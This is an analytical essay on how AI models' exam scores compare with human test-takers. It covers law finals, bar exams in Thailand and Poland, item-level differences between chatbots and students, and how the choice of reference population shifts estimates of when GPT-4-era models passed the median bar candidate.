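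AI models can probably still improve on multiple-choice law questions. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which Descrybe, a legal AI company, compared its product with ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 questions. Of these, 40 were missed by at least one of the three general models, 11 by at least two, and 1 by all three. That makes 40 + 11 + 1 = 52 errors in 600 answers, so the general models averaged about 91%. Descrybe had no reason to overstate its competitors' scores, so this average is more likely to be too low than too high.

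Two or more models missed the same question 11 times, compared with about four times expected if their errors were unrelated. Some questions therefore seem to be hard for all of the models, although Descrybe argues that their errors hardly overlap.

### Law school finals graded on the students' curve

*AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*, by Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues, reports how OpenAI's o3 did on eight final exams at the University of Maryland in spring 2025. Professors graded o3's answers to their own exams on the same curve as their students' answers, so each grade reflects a place in that year's class rather than a published percentile. o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, the professors had found that answers from GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, would have earned between a B+ and a D.

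The professors could explain two of the weaker grades. In Administrative Law, o3's training data didn't include the Supreme Court decision overruling *Chevron*, a central case in the course. In Secured Transactions, the professors hadn't given o3 a key part of the instructions. For another exam, they also gave o3 one professor's 70,000 words of class notes, and it did slightly worse.

Blair-Stanek and Tobin repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, set to reason for longer. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists two A+s, a B+ and five grades in between, apparently three As and two A-s. They conclude that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse, which may be a sign of a plateau.

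That conclusion depends on how they treat o3's two explained grades. On a common scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and a B 3.0, o3 averaged 3.78 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.91. Leaving out those two grades, in Administrative Law and Secured Transactions, raises o3's average to 3.98. Excusing a missing instruction is fair, but ignorance of a major new case is a real weakness in a law exam. The professors acknowledge that with eight grades a year, a difference this size could easily be chance. The grades also have a ceiling, since an answer far better than every student's still gets an A+.

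The 2025 grading was not truly blind. For a later semester, the professors planned to have the registrar paste AI answers, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, into the normal exam software so that nobody could tell which paper was the model's. Until then, their grades are open to the same doubt as the marks for GPT-4's bar essays. The percentile of an A+ also depends on the class size and the curve, which the professors do not give in their summaries.

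*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026) compared models with law professors instead of students. Sixteen US contracts professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours, answered them, and then judged 2,918 pairs of human and AI answers without knowing who had written which. The AI answers won 75% of the time, and the models did about as well as the best professor. A win rate is similar to a percentile, because it gives the chance of beating a randomly chosen member of the group. These professors know far more contract law than most bar candidates, so 75% here is arguably more impressive than the 90th percentile of February bar takers. However, language models are well suited to writing short explanations for students, and the professors may not have polished their answers.

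### Bar essays marked blind in Thailand

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) used stricter blinding in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. They held a mock Thai bar exam for 42 law students and legal practitioners who were preparing for the real one. The candidates had three hours to handwrite three essays on civil and commercial law without electronic aids. Eight AI models answered the same questions without search tools. The researchers copied the models' answers into the standard booklets and mixed them with the human candidates' answers. They did not tell the examiners that any candidate was an AI.

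Three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council had written the questions and model answers, so no AI could have found them online. Each examiner marked all 50 candidates' answers to one question, out of 10 points.

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
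| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the 8 models | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| Average of the 42 people | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The models averaged one point more than the people, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The models' own scores varied widely. Claude and Gemini each scored 20, one point behind the best human candidate, which put them at roughly the 95th percentile. Grok beat only the four weakest people, which put it at about the 10th percentile. With a gap this large, a percentile for "AI" on this exam would mean little without the name of the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as far apart in OpenAI's bar exam figures, but these eight models were all available at the same time.

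The usual pass mark for three questions is 15 points. According to the paper's text, two models passed, but its table shows three. By the table's count, 38% of the models passed, compared with 36% of the people (15 of 42).

The models had the most trouble with the first question, which tested the difference between the rules on partners' dealings with each other and the rules on their liability to outsiders. Models that cited only one set of rules lost most of the points, and two scored zero. Models that get nearly every LSAT question right can still do badly on an essay like this, which requires knowledge of specific provisions of Thai law, whereas the LSAT supplies all the information a candidate needs.

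All three examiners also marked a sample of 15 answers, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. On the second question, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive provision. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The official marking rules do not cover this case. A different examiner could therefore have lowered a candidate's score by six points out of 30, enough to turn a comfortable pass into a failure.

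An experiment that relied on AI markers would have missed this disagreement and made the marks look more certain than they are. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark the same sample. Of these, 22 scored the disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none matched the strict one.

### An official exam in Poland

A Polish experiment used a more experienced comparison group. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates must have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years of relevant experience, and in 2025 they were competing for 13 positions. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part, in which candidates have 120 minutes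 to write a judgment on a case.

In a study of a legal exam by Karp and colleagues, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, did reasonably well on the multiple-choice test. None passed the written part, which the official examining committee marked. The models cited provisions incorrectly, invented material and argued poorly, even though the researchers had built a system that could look up the relevant law for them. The researchers cite an earlier study in which models passed the multiple-choice stage of Brazil's bar exam but did badly on the written stage.

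This result is probably a poor guide to the best models of the time, because the researchers did not test o3, which earned three A+s in Maryland the same year. But it suggests that the gap between GPT-4's multiple-choice and writing scores was not due only to the US bar exam or the two people who marked its essays.

### Brazil's university entrance exam

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) compared 20 models with the average results of the more than 4 million students who took Brazil's national university entrance exam, the ENEM, in 2024. All 20 beat the average in languages, humanities and natural sciences, and only the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it in mathematics. o3 answered every language question correctly and scored at least 94% in each of the other areas. The questions are multiple choice, so the scores don't depend on whether markers were blinded or how severely they marked.

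Godoy removed every question that needed a picture, graph or map, and took the students' averages from another study, so the models and the students may not have answered the same questions. The exam papers are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

An average is also an undemanding standard, and beating it doesn't show whether a model would rank at the 60th percentile or the 99th. The 20 models averaged 86% on ENEM questions from 2010 to 2024, but 68% and 61% on the much harder exams of two selective Brazilian engineering schools. Godoy gives no student results for these two exams. Their applicants are presumably much better at mathematics than ENEM takers in general, so the models' advantage over people could be smaller there or disappear.

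### Comparing a shared exam with a published table

Two of the researchers marked GPT-4's bar exam essays, while official graders had marked those of the candidates it was compared with. Any difference in strictness between the two groups of markers affected GPT-4's percentile, and no choice of reference population could have fixed this. The Thai design avoids the problem because a strict examiner lowered the marks of people and models alike, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the marks themselves. The Maryland curve has the same advantage, provided that the professors graded the model's papers as they would a student's.

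The Thai comparison group has only 42 candidates, so each accounts for 2.4 percentile points. If they were a random sample of all bar candidates, a score in the middle of the group would have a margin of error of about 15 percentile points either way. They were volunteers in a mock exam, so they may also have prepared less than people sitting the real one. LSAC's tables cover hundreds of thousands of test results, which makes sampling error negligible. On the LSAT, a computer can mark every answer and LSAC corrects for differences in difficulty, so a published table is the better source until models reach the maximum score.

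For written exams, comparing a model with a few dozen people whose papers go to the same examiners is more informative than using a published table covering thousands. GPT-4's percentile on the written half of the bar exam was very sensitive to small differences in marking, and no published table can correct for differences between groups of graders.

Even when models and students take the same exam, some conditions differ. The Thai candidates wrote by hand for up to three hours, while each model received one question at a time and didn't have to divide its time among questions. The Thai and Maryland results also use only one set of answers per model, although a model can easily take an exam repeatedly. Mixing several papers from the same model in with the students' papers, without the examiners' knowledge, would show how much of the model's rank was due to chance.

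## Whether equal scores show equal ability

A model and a law graduate who both score 298 on the bar exam have the same percentile in any reference population. Many readers also infer that the two are about equally good at law, which they can do only by assuming that a score means the same thing for a model as for the people in the percentile table. Testing this assumption takes evidence about which questions models and people get right, and about what else each can do. Stricter marking or a better comparison group can't test it.

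### Validity and measurement invariance

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a candidate who sees the exam paper the night before. Examiners would disqualify this candidate, however high the score, because the score would no longer show what the candidate knows. A score can also be valid for one conclusion but not for another. GPT-4's bar result is good evidence that it can answer multiple-choice questions about contracts, but much weaker evidence that it can advise a client.

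Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that candidates of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the geography teacher sets a quiz in which candidates name the capital of Burkina Faso and pick the steeper of two paths on a contour map. Among the students, 40% know the capital and 80% read the map correctly. A model that takes the quiz many times gets the capital right 80% of the time and the map 40% of the time. Both average 1.2 points out of 2, but the students would do better on the tasks of a walking guide, who has to read a map perhaps nine times for every capital city that comes up. On that mix, the students would be right 76% of the time (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40) and the model 44% (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80).

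Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a candidate's answers, ξ is the ability that the test measures, y is a level of that ability, and g is the group. F is the probability distribution of the answers. The equation requires that, for anyone who already knows a candidate's ability, learning that the candidate is a model adds nothing to a prediction of its answers. To test this, researchers can fit a simple equation to each question:

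score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + noise

The number αᵢ represents how easy the question is, and λᵢ represents how strongly the ability affects the answer. If either number differs between people and models, a person and a model with the same ability can have different chances of answering correctly. In the geography quiz, the capital question is easier for the model and the map question is easier for the students.

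Sühr and colleagues, who cite GPT-4's exam table as an example, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The researchers want the field to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. That seems too sweeping, because someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 earned enough points to pass doesn't need measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way for models and people. Invariance matters when someone wants to infer from a percentile what else the model can do.

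### Which questions models and people find hard

Test developers have long checked whether questions work differently for men and women, or for native and non-native speakers. They compare the groups question by question because comparing only total scores can lead to wrong conclusions about fairness, as the tutorial *Checking Equity* explains. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied the same method to chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026). They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

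On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, a difference of about one question. Their results on individual questions differed much more.

| Chemistry question | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| 17: conservation of mass in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 16: concentration after several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 19: oxidation and electron transfer | 37% | 80% |
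| 12: what happens when salt dissolves | 56% | 87% |
| 7: particles in a solution, with diagrams | 97% | 67% |
| 14: mass from a volume of gas, in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| 15: gas volumes, with an implied condition | 78% | 37% |
| 6: particles in a solution, with diagrams | 92% | 48% |

The chatbots' and students' results differed by an average of 26 percentage points per question across all 22 questions. The chatbots did better on 14 questions and the students on 8, so most of the gaps canceled out in the totals. The correlation between the two groups' results is about −0.07, where 1 means that both find the same questions hard and 0 means no relationship. Knowing which questions students found hard would therefore not have helped predict the chatbots' mistakes on this test.

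Zeinfeld and colleagues then compared students and chatbots with equal scores on the rest of the test. For each question, they predicted the chance of a right answer from the candidate's score on the other questions, then checked whether knowing if the candidate was a chatbot improved the prediction. It improved the prediction meaningfully for 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The analysis flagged no entrance exam questions in any run. On the chemistry test, it was unreliable for three questions that hardly tracked overall ability, including one of the original ten.

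Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well on questions that called for applying formal rules, and badly on those that involved diagrams, implied meanings or long calculations. They knew which questions the analysis had flagged and didn't look at the others, so their explanations are only suggestive. The chatbots' 76% is an average of strong new models and weaker old ones, so it may not describe any single model well.

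The differences between human and AI answers are systematic enough to help detect cheating. *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025) describes a method that looks for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. The method detected differences between people and the paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on many more questions, drawn from four exams, with difficulty ratings from real test takers. Over 300 medical students had tried each question from the US medical licensing exam.

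| Exam | Questions | Correlation of difficulty for models and people | Share of all questions that over 90% of models solved | Same, for the hardest third for people | Share of the easiest third that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
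| SAT Math | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low, though partly because the models did so well. When nearly every model gets a question right, there is little variation to compare. On the SAT, questions that people found hard were also clearly harder for models. But on the medical exam, how hard a question was for people made little difference, since most models solved 70% of the hardest questions and 76% of all questions. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) describes a similar mismatch on China's university entrance exam, where models' scores did not consistently follow the difficulty of the questions.

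The last column is more favorable to the models, since hardly any questions were easy for people but too hard for most models. The chemistry results look worse, probably because that test included diagrams, while Li and colleagues removed the SAT reading questions that depended on figures. Equal scores on a text-only exam are therefore less likely to hide a strange gap in a model's abilities than equal scores on an exam with pictures.

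The mismatch is a practical problem for exam boards, which must try out new questions on people to find out how hard they are. Models could do this more cheaply if the same questions were hard for models and people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil, in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. Asking a strong model to imitate a weak student doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues tried this, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

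### Whether skills go together in models

An exam can test only a small part of a subject. A few questions on contracts can represent all of contract law because people who answer them well usually know the rest too. A model's abilities might not be connected in the same way, in which case its score would be little guide to how well it would answer other questions.

The accuracies Li and colleagues published suggest that models good at one exam skill tend to be good at others. Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy in SAT Math and accuracy in SAT Reading and Writing is about 0.89. It is still about 0.86 without the two weakest models, which were far behind in both.

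But models seem to acquire these skills in a different order from people. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 71% of the medical licensing questions correctly but only 23% of the SAT Math questions. That combination would be very unusual in a person, since medical students have generally mastered high-school mathematics years earlier. The medical score is surprisingly high for such a small model, which may have seen some of the questions in training. GPT-5 scored between 92% and 98% on all four exams, so the imbalance had largely disappeared by then. Exam scores are probably a better guide to general ability for strong recent models than they were for the models of 2023.

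### Open books, time limits and effort

The bar exam is closed-book, but Martínez argues in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* that GPT-4 could in effect take it "open-book" because it had absorbed so much text in training. If so, its score overstates its legal ability relative to people, who have to memorize the rules.

The medical exam results fit this objection well, because that exam requires more specialized knowledge than the other three, and how hard people found the questions mattered least there. However, broad recall can't explain GPT-4's high score on the LSAT, which supplies all the information a candidate needs. A model also can't check its memory against the page, as a person with an open book can. The models that took the Polish appeal chamber exam invented material even when they had a system for looking up the law.

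Recall is also a real ability, and a model still has it after the exam. But lawyers can look up the law at work, so a model's advantage in recall is worth less there than in the exam room. A fairer comparison for predicting performance at work would let the human candidates use books.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Bar candidates' essay marks depend partly on how quickly they can think and write. GPT-4 had no time limit, but models write essays so quickly that one would hardly have mattered. A timed exam is a fair comparison for urgent work, but it overstates the model's ability relative to a lawyer's if the lawyer would normally have all afternoon for the task. For reasoning models, the closest equivalent to a time limit is a limit on how much they can think before answering. Switching off GPT-5's thinking phase lowered its score on the 2025 LSAT by about five percentage points.

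Bar candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so they may not try as hard as they could. By a rough calculation, if every first-time taker had tried harder and scored 10 points higher, GPT-4 would have been at about the 50th percentile instead of the 62nd. But limited effort doesn't explain why GPT-4 ranked so much higher in multiple choice than in writing, unless candidates neglect the multiple-choice half of the exam much more than the written half. It is also a poor explanation for GPT-4's LSAT percentile, because law school applicants have strong reasons to score as high as they can.

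### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against professional exams

In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that professional exams are not a valid way to compare people with models. They first cited evidence of memorization, noting that GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces programming problems published before September 5, 2021, but none published after September 12, around the end of its training data.

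They did not think removing leaked questions would solve the problem, because they saw memorization as a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a particular bar question has still seen many close variants, so it may need only shallow reasoning where a person has to reason deeply. People can use that deeper reasoning later in their work, but a model's right answer doesn't show that it can reason that way. Bar exam questions also resemble each other far more than they resemble a lawyer's tasks, so even training on different exam questions could make a model look more useful than it is.

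Narayanan and Kapoor argue that professional exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which models are good at, and neglect practical skills that are hard to standardize. Martínez similarly says that the bar exam tests general legal principles instead of the law of any particular state. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to study professionals who use AI tools in their real work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about shallow reasoning has weakened. Leading models did as well on an LSAT given after their training data ended as on tests they might have seen. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned a business school question that ChatGPT got wrong after someone changed a few details, but one of their readers soon tried it on GPT-4, which answered correctly every time. However, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on testing language models, describes results in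 which top reasoning models such as o3 matched human accuracy but often relied on unintended shortcuts. A shortcut that works throughout an exam could fail on a real task.

The criticism of the exams' content has held up better, because the models gave weak written answers in Poland and uneven ones in Thailand. It also applies to human candidates, since a person can pass the bar exam and be a poor lawyer.

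### What exam scores predict

One reply to these objections is that exams do predict performance in people. Law schools use the LSAT because applicants with higher scores tend to get better grades. The same link has to be shown separately for models, and some evidence supports it. An early version of o1 and its successors ranked far above GPT-4 on the LSAT, and o3 also earned much better grades than GPT-4-turbo on the Maryland law finals, though this evidence is limited because those finals were exams too.

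Another reply is that nobody designed these exams around the strengths or weaknesses of AI models, whereas the creators of an AI benchmark may choose questions that current models get wrong. That makes the exams more neutral, but they were still designed around people. Examiners prefer questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones, so an exam may never test a skill that every candidate has, and a model that lacks it would lose no points. Examiners also write wrong answers that appeal to people with common misconceptions. On the chemistry question about salt, the chatbots usually avoided such an answer, which gave them an advantage over students that might not carry over to other chemistry tasks.

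As models' exam results have improved, so have their results on other tasks, which would be a strange coincidence if they were learning only how to take exams. The 2026 Stanford study is a useful test because its task was close to part of contracts professors' real job. The professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in 75% of blind comparisons. One of the two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had missed only one to three of the 77 questions on the 2025 LSAT. The other, NotebookLM, runs largely on the same model but could also consult the professors' casebook.

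Salinas and colleagues report that Gemini won 74% of comparisons on hypotheticals, which asked it to apply the law to new facts, and 77% on questions about a particular case or code. The small difference suggests that the models didn't win mainly through recall. NotebookLM, which had the casebook, won only about 40% of its comparisons with plain Gemini, and 42% on questions that the casebook could answer. Perhaps Gemini already knew the material, or the long text distracted NotebookLM.

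All 16 professors favored the AI answers overall, and the least enthusiastic chose them in 56% of comparisons. Professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for answers by individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the best professors did at least as well as the models on this measure. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other stylistic features explained only part of the AI advantage.

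Alexander reports that Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that GPT-4's weak bar essays suggested language models, at least on their own, struggle with tasks that resemble a lawyer's daily work. He may well have been right about GPT-4, but the Stanford result is hard to reconcile with his claim if it applies to language models in general. The models in that study were two years newer and handled short legal analysis well.

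Salinas and colleagues also checked an AI judge against the professors' votes, then used it to rank nine more AI systems. All nine ranked above the professors on average. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest, came first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the oldest, came last among the AI systems. But Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer model wasn't always better at this task.

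The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, which doesn't establish that the answer was correct. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how to use such tools to improve learning is still an open question. The 16 participants were also volunteers from a pool of 60, but professors from top law schools were overrepresented, which probably made the human competition stronger.

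The study's conditions were closer to an exam than to most legal work. The researchers asked professors to spend at most three minutes writing each answer, without doing research, and told the models to aim for about 90 words. Professors with an hour and a law library would presumably have written better answers, and the study doesn't show whether Gemini would have beaten those answers.

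## How the reference population moves the estimated crossing point

Some writers have used OpenAI's exam percentiles to argue that AI moves through the range of human ability very quickly. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reproduces GPT-4's exam scores. It says that the one year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 often took models "from well below median human performance to the top of the human range". The most striking case is the bar exam, where the models rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

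In OpenAI's table, scores often rose from below the median with GPT-3.5 to around the 80th percentile or higher with GPT-4, as they did on the bar exam, the LSAT, GRE Quantitative and AP Macroeconomics. However, GPT-3.5 was already above the median on the SAT, GRE Verbal and AP Biology, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 came near the top on the two AP English exams.

Aschenbrenner mainly extrapolates from growth in computing power, better algorithms and additions such as tools. He expects another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and he uses the exam percentiles as supporting evidence of how large such jumps are compared with the differences between people.

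Before GPT-4 came out, the research group AI Impacts had studied how long AI took to cross the range of human performance, but not on exams. Its index page *Range of human performance*, last edited in October 2022, lists studies of chess, Go, English draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

Others have made looser arguments from the bar exam. Illinois Tech said GPT models went from 0% to nearly 76% on the MBE, the multiple-choice half, in about four years. The 0%, which was GPT-2's score, is misleading because random guessing would get 25%, as *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* points out. GPT-2 presumably gave no usable answers. The newsletter One Useful Thing used OpenAI's percentile chart to discuss how fast AI was improving, but called the chart "a bit misleading", partly because the models might have seen the questions before.

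None of these arguments specifies a reference population. The choice of population has a large effect on the estimated date when models passed people and a smaller effect on how quickly they appear to have done so.

### When models passed the median bar candidate

GPT-3.5 scored 213 on the simulated bar exam and GPT-4 scored 298. To estimate when models reached a score in between, plot the two scores against training compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances multiply compute by equal factors, and draw a straight line between them. Call the horizontal distance 1, so that GPT-3.5 is at 0 and GPT-4 is at 1. Models then reach any given score at

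position = (score − 213) ÷ (298 − 213)

Martínez estimates that the average first-time taker scores 287.6. On a normal curve the average is also the median, so models pass the median first-timer at 74.6 ÷ 85, or 0.88. The other rows below use the same assumptions as the earlier percentile estimates: a standard deviation of 34 and repeaters who score 32 points lower.

| Reference population | Median score | Position where models pass it |
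|---|---|---|
| 71% repeaters, as in February | 264.5 | 0.61 |
| 23% repeaters, as in July | 280.7 | 0.80 |
| First-time takers | 287.6 | 0.88 |
| Passers (first-timers with 270 or more) | 300.8 | 1.03 |

From the Illinois percentile charts, which are based on real candidates, Martínez reads median scores of about 264 for February and 282 for July. Models would pass the February median 60% of the way from GPT-3.5's score of 213 to GPT-4's 298, and the July median 81% of the way.

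The four medians are 36.3 points apart from top to bottom, or 0.43 of the distance between the two models. The last one is also on the far side of GPT-4. In March 2023 it would have been correct to write that AI had overtaken the typical bar candidate, and also that it had not quite overtaken the typical person who passes on the first attempt. (Including people who pass on a later attempt would bring that crossing back to just under 1.)

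The estimated crossing point depends as much on the part of the exam as on the reference population. JD Supra gives MBE scores of 116 for GPT-3.5 and 158 for GPT-4, which leaves 97 and 140 of their total scores for the written half. First-timers average about 143.8 on each half. Models therefore passed the median first-timer in multiple choice 0.66 of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but in writing they would pass at 1.09, after GPT-4. The total score puts the crossing at 0.88, even though GPT-4 had not reached the median in writing.

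Prompting has a smaller effect, but not a trivial one. Across the MBE scores that Martínez obtained by changing the instructions, GPT-4's total would range from 290 to 304. If GPT-3.5's score stayed the same, the crossing point for first-timers would range from 0.97 to 0.82.

### What the difference means in training compute

Converting these positions into amounts of compute requires estimates, because OpenAI kept the training figures secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table whose figures match Epoch AI's, lists GPT-3.5 at about 2.6 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, GPT-4 used roughly 8.1 times as much compute, a little under one order of magnitude more.

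On the straight line, models reach the median February taker with about 3.6 times GPT-3.5's compute and the median passer with about 8.7 times. The choice of population thus changes the estimated compute by a factor of

8.1^0.43 ≈ 2.4

How much time that difference represents depends on how it is measured. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year over the long run, so a factor of 2.4 takes about nine months. OpenAI said it trained GPT-3.5 a year before GPT-4, and 0.43 of that year is about five months. The two models were released less than four months apart, and 0.43 of that gap is about six weeks. Release dates are the least reliable of the three measures because they mostly reflect when OpenAI chose to publish.

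The compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. At 30% of peak speed, these chips would take about 104 days to perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% about 62 days. Both percentages are normal for large training runs, so the same number of chips running for the same number of days could easily perform quite different amounts of compute.

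Less is known about GPT-3.5. The table lists its size as possibly 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A Microsoft paper gave the same figure, but its authors reportedly retracted it because they did not know the parameter count.

The table gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the GPT-3.5 figure is exactly right, GPT-4 used between 3.2 and 17 times as much compute, and the choice of population moves the estimated crossing point by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. If the GPT-3.5 estimate is about as uncertain as the one for GPT-4 and the errors are independent, that factor is roughly 1.5 to 4.

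Even this may be too confident. The table labels both models "Speculative", a category that Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines as accurate to within a factor of about 31 either way, with GPT-4 as its example. If both estimates could be that far off, GPT-4 might even have used less compute than GPT-3.5, which is very hard to believe. The label is based on the least certain of several figures, including the size of the training data, so it probably overstates the uncertainty about compute. The narrower interval seems more sensible, but 2.4 is still only an estimate.

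Aschenbrenner prefers to measure "effective compute", which adds the benefit of better algorithms to the number of operations. By his rough estimate, algorithms may account for about half of the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, measured in orders of magnitude. If the same held from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the effective gap would be about 66-fold instead of 8-fold, and the choice of population would move the estimated crossing point by a factor of about 6, though the positions in the table would not change.

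### How long it takes to cross the human range

The speed argument depends more on the gap between weak and strong candidates than on when models pass the median. On a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations below and above the mean. For first-time takers, these are scores of about 244 and 331, which models reach at 0.36 and 1.39.

If OpenAI's percentiles are taken at face value, the 10th percentile falls at 0 and the 90th at 1. Using first-time test takers as the reference population moves both points later by almost 0.4, but the distance between them stays close to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other groups.

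| Reference population | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's percentiles at face value | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Illinois chart, February 2019 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Illinois chart, July 2018 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| First-time takers | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Passers | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.72 |

A stronger population moves the whole range later, but only a population with more varied scores widens it. OpenAI's 10th and 90th percentiles are 85 points apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 33, close to the 34 estimated for first-timers. Their midpoint implies a median of 255.5, almost exactly the estimated average for repeaters. In effect, the two percentiles fit a population of repeaters, whose scores vary about as much as first-timers' but average 32 points lower. The fit is partly luck, because the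 10th percentile was wrong for GPT-3.5 even on the February chart.

Martínez's correction therefore does little to weaken the claim about speed. Measured against first-timers, models need about 8.6 times as much compute to go from the 10th percentile to the 90th. If they are compared with qualified lawyers by counting only candidates who passed, the crossing comes later but takes only about 4.5 times as much compute, because the pass mark excludes the lowest scores and leaves the remaining candidates closer together.

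Martínez finds the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 arguably at least as impressive on his figures, because GPT-3.5 also ranks lower than OpenAI reported. Among first-timers, his estimates rise from about the 2nd percentile to the 62nd. But the 62nd percentile isn't the top of the human range, so the correction does rule out the second half of Aschenbrenner's description for the bar exam.

The result also depends on what counts as a generation. Aschenbrenner lists GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about a 70-fold increase. GPT-3.5 is roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. By his count, crossing most of the field of first-time test takers would then take about half a generation, even faster than in the usual version of the argument.

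More than a third of the first-timers' range lies above GPT-4's score of 298, the highest of any model in the calculation. The result therefore assumes that scores would keep rising at the same rate per order of magnitude from 298 to 331. If progress slowed near the top of the exam, the true width would be greater.

### Interpolating percentiles instead of scores

A model would match the median first-timer 0.88 of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with about 6.3 times GPT-3.5's compute. Most readers of OpenAI's announcement saw only the percentiles, and a straight line from 10 to 90 puts the median crossing at the halfway point, with 2.9 times the compute. A model at that point would score 255.5, which is the 17th percentile of first-timers.

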